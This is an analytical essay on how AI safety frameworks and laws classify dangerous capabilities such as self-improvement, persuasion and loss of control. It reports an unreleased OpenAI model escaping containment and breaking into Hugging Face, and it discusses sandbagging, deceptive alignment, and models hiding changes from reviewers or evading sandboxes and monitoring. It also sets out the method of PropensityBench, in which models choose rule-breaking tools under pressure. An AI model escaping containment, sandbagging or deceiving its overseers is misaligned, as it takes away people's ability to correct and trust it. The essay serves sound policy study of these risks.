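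OpenAI's 2025 framework has five Research Categories. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers self-replication, resisting shutdown, and breaking the law to get resources. Sandbagging is when a model does worse on a test than it would in real use, which makes the test useless. Undermining Safeguards covers deception and sabotage aimed at the controls on the model. The fifth category is Nuclear and Radiological.

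OpenAI gives two reasons why a capability might belong here. It may need more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it may cause no direct harm but weaken the safeguards against other dangers. Sandbagging fits the latter description well, since it harms nobody until a company releases a model whose hacking skill it has underestimated. (One could describe self-improvement in a similar way, as something that does its damage through other capabilities, yet OpenAI tracks it.)

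The tests' oddest result concerns nuclear weapons, the clearest example of mass harm. OpenAI tracked them in 2023 as part of a wider category. It later moved them out of that category because fissile material is hard to get and because the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified, so nobody outside a classified setting can study the subject fully. The scarcity of material is a good reason to think that a chatbot adds little to the risk. The secrecy limits what OpenAI can find out, but it doesn't affect how dangerous a model would be in the hands of someone who had the material.

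The main weakness of requiring that a risk be measurable is that measurability depends partly on the skill and access of the people doing the testing, whereas the other four tests concern the danger itself. A capability might fail the requirement simply because nobody has worked on measuring it for long enough. A decent reply is that a company can't know when to act if nobody can measure the threshold. OpenAI's Research Categories are a compromise between these two points, and how well it works depends on whether OpenAI ever promotes any of them to its Tracked Categories. It wrote in 2025 that self-replication and long-range autonomy "could qualify in the future".

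### From model autonomy to self-improvement

The first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 2023. It had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Self-improvement had no category of its own. OpenAI planned to rate its models' risk in each category before and after mitigations.

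In May 2026 OpenAI published a third list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators. The table compares the main capabilities across all three lists.

| Capability | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Category: cybersecurity | Tracked Category | Category: cyber offense |
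| Biological and chemical weapons | Part of CBRN | Tracked Category | Part of CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of CBRN | Research Category | Part of CBRN |
| Persuasion | Category: persuasion | Removed | Category: harmful manipulation |
| Self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control |
| Self-replication | Part of model autonomy | Research Category | No category of its own |

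Cyberattack is the only row that hardly changes. The models improved greatly over those two and a half years, but new abilities don't explain why persuasion was removed from one list and added to another.

The model autonomy category had combined self-replication with skill at AI research, though a model can have either without the other. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI split the category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication, which it called "distinct aspects" of the old category.

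OpenAI gave two reasons for separating self-improvement from autonomy and self-replication. The first was that self-improvement poses a distinct risk of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, which would be hard to track and could have severely harmful consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI described this risk as plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", which are terms from the five tests. The second, practical reason was that OpenAI tests for self-improvement differently than for the other two, so a single rating for all three would have combined results from different tests.

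The practical reason is convincing. If one category contains both a test of whether a model can debug training code and a test of whether it can rent a server under a false name, the company can't tell from a high rating what to fix. The argument about risk is less rigorous. "Potentially irremediable" is weaker than the test, which requires the harm to be immediate or inevitable. And if the consequences are hard to predict, it is also hard to trace the pathway from faster research to thousands of deaths. OpenAI's threat model describes part of that pathway, in which new capabilities and risks could appear faster than the company's oversight can identify and deal with them, and people might lose control of the AI system itself.

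OpenAI did not make the other two Tracked Categories because it considered their threat models not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that those categories get. It also defined self-replication narrowly, requiring that the model cause severe harm by surviving, copying itself, gathering resources and committing crimes without using a capability from a Tracked Category. A model that escaped by hacking would fall at least partly under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it limits the self-replication category to scenarios in which a model with little hacking ability does severe harm.

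### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI explained in one paragraph why it removed persuasion. It wrote that the framework deals with risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI did not go through the five tests one by one, but its reference to severe harm suggests that severity was the main obstacle.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need a response from society as a whole. It cited its work with a group that sets standards for showing where media came from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. OpenAI may well be right about this, but a risk that needs a public response can still be one that a company should test for. OpenAI tracks the risk of bioweapons, for example, even though that risk requires public health agencies as well as safeguards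 on models.

OpenAI's policies still cover persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, lists three ways the company now handles it: through the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave; by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and by investigating misuse, including influence operations, which are covert attempts to steer public opinion.

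All three cover what models tend to do or how customers use them. None sets a level of persuasive *ability* at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back, so a model could become far better at changing people's minds without triggering anything in the framework. The Model Spec is also partly aspirational. OpenAI rewrote it in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company admitted current models don't fully reflect the new text.

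*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the removal of persuasion the one big change its writer was "definitely not okay with". The writer agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem but didn't think this excused OpenAI, and objected that persuasion had not even become a Research Category. The complaint is fair on OpenAI's own terms, because Research Categories exist for capabilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI gives no reason in the framework's paragraph on persuasion for not making it one.

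The same commentary praised the 2023 version for including persuasion when similar frameworks at other labs did not. If that was accurate, version 2 brought OpenAI closer to its competitors. OpenAI also acknowledged some borrowing. It based its five criteria partly on a Meta framework, and its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel an Anthropic policy. Similar lists at several companies are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because the companies read each other's policies and did not all develop their lists independently.

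Some news reports still get OpenAI's list of categories wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) named both harmful persuasion and AI self-improvement as categories in the framework. No version of the framework has had both. The 2023 text included persuasion but had no separate category for self-improvement, and the 2025 text added that category and removed persuasion.

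### A second list for regulators

The confusion is understandable, because since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a published list that does include a form of persuasion. That list is in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, chiefly California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies alongside the list in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new framework.

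The new document sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers, among other things, a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That dollar amount is less than a hundredth of what the Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI also defines "harmful manipulation" to include election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes, which are political harms that the other definition leaves out.

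But OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three categories. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, and none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand, because many of the risks, such as influence operations, depend on how people use the system. For example, a laboratory test of persuasiveness would not measure the effect of a propagandist's thousand fake accounts, which may affect the damage done more than how well the model writes.

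That is a better argument for leaving persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework than the one in the 2025 text, because it is based on measurability, one of the five tests, and includes a reason. It isn't decisive, though, since hackers also differ in what they do with the same tool, and OpenAI still tests for hacking.

Self-improvement moved in the opposite direction and lost its own category. In the regulatory document, OpenAI names it as one source of loss of control, along with misalignment and deception. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory too, "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement". So OpenAI still regards self-improvement as the best-understood part of the category.

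The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. One helps a company decide where to concentrate its effort, and the other shows regulators that the company has covered what the law requires. This gives limited support to the view that categories should pass fixed tests. The tests can produce a consistent list, but only after someone has chosen a purpose and a definition of harm, and whether the list includes persuasion depends heavily on that choice.

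### Where fixed tests fall short

The five tests assess each capability separately, but Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst outcomes to involve several at once. OpenAI recognises at least one such combination. In its cybersecurity threat model, it warns that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all other risks. Yet it classifies long-range autonomy as only a Research Category.

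OpenAI has handled the problem by adding the combination of capabilities to the threat model of a category it already tracks. This works only when somebody has thought of the combination. If a capability seems harmless alone and nobody has identified the other capability that would make it dangerous, it would fail the plausibility test and go untracked. The repository's broad class does include such capabilities, but it gives nobody a particular reason to examine them.

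The Hugging Face break-in showed that even when a capability passes the measurability test, people can misjudge how much of it a particular model has. Hacking had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, with a threat model, thresholds and tests. Yet Constantin reported that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity is among the easier capabilities to measure, since a break-in either works or it doesn't. Such errors would presumably be more common for self-improvement, where testers have to estimate how much faster a whole company is working.

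Since then, OpenAI has tied some of its safeguards to a model's general capability. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. By November 2026 it was monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These rules apply even to models without a high rating in any Tracked Category. Which capabilities make the list therefore matters less, at least for monitoring, though the list still determines which thresholds OpenAI writes and which specialised tests it runs.

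### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the rewrite to models approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had imagined years earlier, mostly in 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

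OpenAI does not appear to have published that version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains the best guide to its categories. No public information shows whether the new version will keep self-improvement or bring back persuasion. Long-range autonomy seems a likely candidate for promotion because OpenAI's models carried out attacks over the summer that nobody had asked for, but that is a guess.

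The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds. It had no models at that level then. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 update as the framework in force. So the model seems to have reached that level before OpenAI revised the framework. OpenAI had not promised to revise it first, and it did tighten its security and monitoring in the meantime. Still, this suggests that fixed criteria need revising on a schedule, since a company that waits for the capability may end up writing the rules while the model is already running.

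OpenAI's other publications since August give some idea of its direction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice, but not whether this would be part of its rewritten framework. Under a safety case, the developer must show that a particular run is safe enough. In principle this could cover a danger that has never had a category, provided that someone thinks to raise it.

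A later proposal moves further away from categories. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for capability thresholds shared across the industry, with developers showing they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

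A general score would avoid arguments about which capabilities to include and would require much less testing than a separate set of tests for each, but it would lose the information the categories were meant to provide. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they run experiments or break into networks, depending on their later training and the tools they have. A company deciding whether to let one of these models work on its successor would need to know how well that model can do such things.

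## The view that self-improvement is a loss-of-control risk

When a model works on its own successor, its instructions usually come from an employee of the company that built it. The company wants the work done, and the model does it on the company's computers. Safety staff who study hacking ask who might attack and whom they might hurt, but those questions have no obvious answer here because there is no attacker and, so far, no victim.

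Some people put self-improvement in a different group from cyberattack and persuasion. Cyberattack and persuasion do most of their harm when someone uses them against someone else. Self-improvement threatens people's ability to direct, correct or shut down AI systems, and it can do so even when everyone involved means well. Several public documents and at least one large developer's framework group the capabilities this way, though their stated reasons don't always match their headings.

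### How a well-meaning company could lose its grip

Suppose a lab has ten engineers who can each review 20 changes a day to the code that trains its models. A new model starts writing 2,000 changes a day. The engineers can read only 200 of them, so they ask a second model to check the rest. The lab keeps working this way because the results are good and its competitors are doing the same.

Six months later, the lab's next model behaves strangely in a test. The cause is somewhere in several hundred thousand changes, most of which no person has read, and a model also wrote the tools for searching them. The engineers might still find the fault, but they can now correct their systems only with help from other AI systems. If those systems share the fault, the engineers may not notice.

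In this scenario, nobody intends harm and the model need not be misaligned. A misaligned model would make things worse, since it could hide a change among the ones nobody reads.

There is also a practical argument, which I find harder to dismiss than the story, about safeguards.

A company can guard against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests, checking who its users are and closing suspicious accounts. These measures don't help when the company's own research department asks a model to improve itself. For that, the company can limit what the model may change without approval, monitor it while it works, and keep enough people who understand the training process. It would take the same measures against a model that resisted correction, so it makes sense for the same staff to plan for both risks.

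### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", broadly large-scale harm from the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code covering these models, specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its summary that companies that sign the code must always assess these four.

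The definitions closely follow the division between misuse and loss of control. Three of the four are about what a model might enable. Cyber offence, for example, concerns "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and manipulation concerns "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". Loss of control is about "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The drafters list self-improvement as one possible origin, along with "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". OpenAI's list for regulators has the same four headings, which is probably why self-improvement no longer has its own category there.

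The code separately lists 14 model capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk. Much as Shevlane and colleagues did in 2023, the drafters put hacking and persuasion in the same list as "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" and, as a separate item, "capabilities to automate AI research and development". The list even includes the ability to process images and audio. The drafters therefore used both a broad class and a loss-of-control heading, for different purposes. A company uses the list of capabilities to help it look for risks, but it must assess the four specified risks whether or not it finds them worrying.

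The two lists differ on autonomy. The loss-of-control definition covers *autonomously* creating or improving AI, but the item on automating research has no such condition. A lab whose staff direct every experiment but use AI to finish in half the time has clearly automated some research, though it is less clear that its staff are losing control.

The drafters also took account of recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the law's articles. The recital lists the risk of models copying themselves or "training other models" separately from problems of control and alignment, so it did not require the drafters to place self-improvement under loss of control.

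### A malfunction and a red line

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists manipulation and cyberattacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliable performance. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

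Bengio and colleagues don't give automated AI research its own heading among the risks. They mention it in their discussion of loss of control, writing that such capabilities "can accelerate loss of control scenarios". This is a weaker claim than the European one. The code's drafters treated self-improvement as a possible source of loss of control, whereas the wording of Bengio and colleagues would also fit a danger that has another cause and that self-improvement only brings about sooner.

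More usefully, they name three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the systems around it are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. They give AI research and critical infrastructure as examples of sensitive environments. The same model might answer customers' questions in one company and run training jobs in another. Only in the second could it start new computing jobs or copy out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can therefore reduce the risk by restricting the model's permissions, without making it worse at research.

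"Malfunction" is an odd word for this scenario. Every system in the imaginary lab did the job it was given, and the engineers lost control because the research was going well.

In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines for AI, one of them on autonomous replication or improvement. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), an AI crosses this line if it can improve itself or another AI without "explicit human approval and assistance".

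The red line covers both self-replication and self-improvement. Grouping them makes sense if the worry is control, because in both cases the number or nature of AI systems changes without a person deciding that it should. A lab with strict approval rules would comply even if its model were excellent at research, while a lab without rules might violate the red line even with a mediocre model.

The weak point of requiring human approval is that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes. An engineer who clicks "approve" 2,000 times a day gives explicit approval each time but probably understands very little of what they are approving.

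### How Google DeepMind arranges its framework

Company frameworks have often listed automated AI research alongside weapons and hacking. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes policies with thresholds for all three. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the policy, instead puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber and harmful manipulation under misuse, and groups machine-learning research with misalignment in another part. Research and misalignment were separate domains until this version, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

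The grouping affects what the company has to do. The security level in the table indicates how well a company should protect a model's weights from theft, and higher numbers mean stronger protection.

| Capability | Group | Risk review before internal use? | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Misuse | Not required | Level 2+ |
| Cyber | Misuse | Not required | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Misuse | Not required | Level 2+ |
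| Stealth and situational awareness | Research and misalignment | If the use is high-risk | Whatever the company judges adequate |
| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | Research and misalignment | If the use is high-risk | Level 3 |
| Full automation of a research team's work | Research and misalignment | If the use is high-risk | Level 4 |

The column on internal use is the best evidence that the separation has a practical effect. For the misuse capabilities, Google DeepMind requires its managers to find the remaining risk acceptable only before the model goes to outside users. For research and misalignment, they must also do so before high-risk use inside the company. This follows from the view's main argument, since a model that automates research can do damage before any customer uses it. However, the company decides which internal uses are high-risk, and it can develop the model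 further without the review.

The reasons for the security levels fit the arrangement less well. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection for research models partly because theft could increase "a threat actor's ability to progress to yet more powerful models". A thief who steals a model to build better ones is misusing it. In the framework, the company acknowledges this overlap by describing research capability as something that could lead to severe harm through misalignment, misuse or structural risks. It placed the capability under the heading it thinks fits best, but that heading doesn't cover every reason for worrying about it.

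Google DeepMind's later safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), goes further in the same direction. It covers the assessment of machine-learning research in a chapter called "Loss of Control", separate from the chapter on misuse. Within that chapter, the company still assesses research risks and loss-of-control risks separately. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it reported that some components were becoming automated with people still involved. A model could presumably give a worrying result on one assessment and a reassuring result on the other, which is a good reason to keep both.

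### What testers measure under these names

The Shanghai AI Laboratory puts the worry about control in its name for the category. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven areas: cyber offense, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D", self-replication, and collusion. The list is flat, so automated research appears alongside hacking and persuasion. But because of the word "uncontrolled", ordinary research help wouldn't obviously qualify.

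Liu and colleagues' February 2026 report concentrated on "misevolution". They studied AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. These agents stored memories of earlier work and made tools for themselves. The danger was that an agent would learn an unsafe shortcut from its memories, or create a harmful tool and keep using it. Reminding the agents about safety gave only superficial protection. They still reused unsafe tools, and got good scores in ways that defeated the purpose of the task, at rates the researchers considered too high to neglect.

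The researchers also watched OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether they picked up bad behaviour from posts there. Using Moltbook did not seem to make the agents less safe. The framework's tests in this area also cover deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to pursue its developers' objective while secretly pursuing another.

None of these tests measures how much a model speeds up AI research. The agents mostly changed their own notes and tools, which is closer to learning during use than to building a successor. A model could double a laboratory's pace of research and still do well on every test, as long as it behaved safely. That may be the right result for someone who thinks control is the whole problem, but the tests in this category measure the wrong thing for someone worried about the pace of research.

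The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, puts simplified AI research tasks under "autonomy skills", together with simplified self-replication tasks. It discusses self-replication again under a separate heading for loss of control, along with sandbagging, but does not include AI research tasks there.

The institute's grouping resembles the "model autonomy" category that OpenAI split up in 2025. The grouping makes testing easier because research and self-replication tasks both require a model to work alone on a computer for a long time. It is less useful for assessing a model that makes human researchers much faster while they stay in charge. Someone comparing the British and Chinese results would need to ignore the names, since the British tasks measure skill and the Chinese ones mostly measure whether an agent stays safe.

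### Laws that name only the harm

American state laws mostly do not classify self-improvement. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways, none of which is self-improvement: by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

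New York's RAISE Act didn't name self-improvement either when the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. That version covered cases in which CBRN weapons, or conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it, caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

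The advantage of a law of this kind is that legislators don't have to predict which skill will cause a disaster or amend the statute each time researchers rename a capability. But a company must work out for itself whether faster AI research could lead to the harm. If it finds the chain of events far-fetched, it can leave self-improvement out of its plans.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well as public release. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as one. A company that has written a threshold for self-improvement could therefore be fined for ignoring it, while a competitor that never wrote one could not. The fine is small for a large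 company, but it gives companies a reason to leave such a threshold out.

The requirement of a single incident is also a poor fit for slow loss of control. The imaginary lab's engineers stopped understanding their own code over six months without any incident. The law's category of evading control would cover a model that escaped, but it's hard to see how it would cover engineers who gradually stopped checking.

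Naming loss of control as a risk does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 companies' frameworks and found the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with companies typically describing open research directions instead. Among public bodies, South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses mainly on risks such as CBRN and cybersecurity, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). If self-improvement were considered purely a loss-of-control risk, the American body might reasonably give it lower priority.

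### Hacking without an attacker

The claim that hacking and persuasion need a human attacker is only roughly true. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling it to.

In other documents, the same skills matter for both malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) separates the two risks, but notes that a rogue AI trying to copy out its own weights would have to be able to "manipulate humans and hack systems". xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) keeps the two kinds of risk and assesses CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation separately, as dual-use capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists persuasion, cyberattacks and AI research together as capabilities relevant to loss of control.

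Defenders of the separation can accept all of this and reply that they are sorting risks, and that one capability may contribute to several. Hacking has its own misuse category because criminals already do it and a better tool would help them immediately, and it can also contribute to loss of control. This position is sensible, but the same reasoning applies to self-improvement. If someone could misuse automated research, it should also be listed under both misuse and loss of control.

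### When the company keeps full control

In a hypothetical case, a company or government has models that do exactly as they are told. Its automated researchers produce a better model every two months, and people approve each one, understand it reasonably well and can switch it off. Within two years the organisation has hacking tools and a technological lead that nobody else can match, and its leaders use them to coerce rivals or stay in power.

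No one has lost the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, so the European code's definition of loss of control isn't met. No model has crossed the scientists' red line, because people approved and assisted every improvement. No model has evaded its developer's control either, so that part of California's definition doesn't apply. But people outside the organisation have lost a great deal of control over its leaders.

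Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap. For its misuse categories, the company considers background checks and access restrictions adequate against misuse by insiders. Those controls might stop a dishonest engineer, but they would not stop a decision by the people who run the company. Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* described the risks from machine-learning research as complex and involving many threat models, which is hard to express with a single heading.

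One reply is that other categories will cover the misuse. If a state uses automated research to build a cyberweapon, the weapon falls under cyber offence, and the research was only a step towards it. This reply works well when the research leads to one identifiable weapon, but less well when the advantage comes from the pace of research, because an organisation that improves everything at once could pass several thresholds before outsiders knew it had passed the first.

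The European code partly addresses this. It lists "risks from concentration of power" among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for further systemic risks, so a company that signs has a reason to consider the obedient-model case. But signatories must always assess loss of control, while they only have to consider whether concentration of power is a systemic risk, and few are likely to conclude that their own success is one.

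A more ambitious reply is to broaden the definition of control. Google DeepMind writes that research capabilities could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which would include the case of a company that advances too fast for any regulator to keep up while still firmly controlling its models. But public control of the company needs different safeguards from the company's control of its models. Approval rules and monitoring only help with the latter, and may even make the company's managers more powerful by giving them a research workforce that never disobeys. For the public to control the managers, outsiders would need to be able to inspect the company's research and find out how fast it was progressing.

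## The view that capabilities are the wrong thing to classify

Some critics conclude that any list of capabilities, however careful, classifies the wrong thing. Even with fully obedient AI researchers, one government could use its technological lead to coerce its rivals, while another might use the same models to cure diseases. These critics would rather look at how people use a model, how the model tends to behave, or what harm builds up over time. Others distrust the lists because companies write them. OpenAI has recently proposed limiting AI capability in general instead of one domain at a time.

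### The same model in two places

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that safety is not a property of a model. They say the harm depends on who uses the model, what they connect it to and how well potential victims can defend themselves, so testing a model alone cannot establish how dangerous it is.

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model gives it to the makers of hospital software three months before anyone else. They fix what it finds, and by the time criminals get the model, most of the easy flaws are gone. If the developer releases the model to everyone on the same day, criminals may find the flaws before the software makers fix them. The model's score on every hacking test is the same in both cases, so someone who wanted to protect the hospitals would learn more from the release plan than from the scores.

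The argument applies to self-improvement too, because AI research takes computers as well as skill. A student with a stolen copy of an excellent research model could run a few small experiments, while the lab that built it could run thousands. So it makes sense to have rules about what the lab may do with the model, and Anthropic has adopted one. According to Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on Reuters, the company will wait two weeks before it uses any new advanced model to help build successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait later. The rule restricts how the model is used, and a company could follow it without measuring how good the model is at research.

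A classification based on deployment can become outdated in an afternoon, because a manager can lift a restriction or a thief can copy the weights. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test in which it was supposed to be contained. If a company had classed that model as low-risk because of where it was running, the classification would have failed when the containment did. A company that knows what the model can do can judge how much depends on containing it.

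Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a capability score is not a measure of risk. But most frameworks already allow for this by judging safeguards as well as capabilities. It's also hard to see how anyone could choose safeguards without some idea of what they have to withstand.

### Abilities, tendencies and outcomes

Another complaint is that the lists mix different kinds of thing. Self-improvement is an ability. Deception is partly an ability, since a convincing lie takes skill, but people mostly worry about whether the model will lie. Loss of control is an outcome that might result from a model's skill, its tendencies, its developers' carelessness or a mixture of these.

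Classifying risks as capabilities causes problems when somebody has to write a test. Asking whether a model can do something makes sense for AI research, but it covers only half of what a tester needs to know about deception, and it makes no sense for loss of control. A tester given only the heading "loss of control" might measure either whether the model could escape or whether it tries to, and one test could give a worrying result while the other gives a reassuring one.

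Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) made a narrower criticism in *PropensityBench*, arguing that safety tests mostly measure what a model can do and leave out what it would do if it had the means. They therefore gave the model the means and observed what it did.

The 979 scenarios cover four domains: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation. In each, the model acts as an agent and has two tools that could finish its job. One is safe, but the other breaks a rule, and the instructions warn the model not to use it and describe the damage it would do. The tools are simulated, so even a model that knows little biology can choose the one that does something dangerous with a pathogen. Because either tool would finish the job, the choice should reflect the model's inclination rather than its skill.

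Then the safe tool stops working. Each correct call to it returns an error, and the message makes clear that the fault lies in the tool's own system. Meanwhile the researchers put the model under one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources, a threat to its survival or a chance to gain power. Running every scenario with every kind of pressure gives 979 × 6 = 5,874 tasks. (They are less consistent about the number of dangerous capabilities, which they give as both 50 and 30.)

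Sehwag and colleagues gave each model a single score for how readily it chose the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure, while OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score of the models they highlighted. All the models did worse under high pressure than under none.

The tools' names also mattered a great deal. One harmful tool's name referred to forcing "privilege escalation", which means gaining access rights that one shouldn't have, to read some logs. The researchers gave it a bland name about enabling direct access to the logs. When they renamed tools this way across the benchmark, without changing what the tools did or the warnings about them, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

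The study supports the complaint in one important respect. Sehwag and colleagues found that general capability and propensity were largely unrelated, so ranking models by skill would tell a developer little about which ones would break a rule. Listing both under "dangerous capabilities" obscures the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

But the scores are a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. The safe tool never works, so a high score shows what a model does when it must either break the rule or fail at its job. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The bigger problem is that new labels can nearly quadruple a model's score, so a company can't count on a low score holding in a setting its testers never tried. This is a good argument for Shevlane and colleagues' rule of assuming misuse or misalignment when classifying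 a model.

PropensityBench has no domain for AI research. Its closest domain is self-proliferation, which covers models that copy, modify or deploy themselves without human oversight. AI research would probably be awkward to add, because one criterion for choosing domains was a clear ethical boundary between good and bad behaviour. A model that copies itself to an outside server without permission has plainly crossed such a boundary, but a model that trains a better model has usually done what it was asked to do.

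Anyone writing a propensity test for self-improvement would have to specify a forbidden version of it. The model might have to choose, for instance, between waiting a week for a safety review of its successor's training data and starting the training run without one. That would be a useful test of whether the model follows the rules for research, but it wouldn't measure how much the model speeds up research.

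### Harms that build up slowly

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe comes from a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller harms that weaken institutions over the years, until the institutions collapse under a shock they would once have survived. The lists of dangerous capabilities suit decisive catastrophes better, as one would expect, since people who worry about takeovers and bioweapons drew up most of them.

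Suppose each new model adds 5% to the number of forged documents that reach a country's courts. No developer would treat a 5% rise as a catastrophe. But after 14 releases the number has roughly doubled (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98), and trials may be running years late. Testing the fourteenth model would not reveal the problem, because that model, like the first, would add only 5% to the forgeries already reaching the courts.

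This argument counts against the way some lists define harm. California's law requires harm from a single incident, and OpenAI's criteria require harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied, so a slow decline in the courts would meet neither definition. The argument counts less against classifying capabilities, because a developer could list a capability such as forging documents if the definition of harm included slow damage.

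If such harm stays slow, a developer could reasonably reply that courts and legislators can respond while it is happening. The doubling takes 14 years at one release a year, which is long enough for a legislature to act, but just over a year at one release a month. So anyone who shares Kasirzadeh's concern has a reason to track AI research automation, even though no single model in the story would cross a threshold for mass harm.

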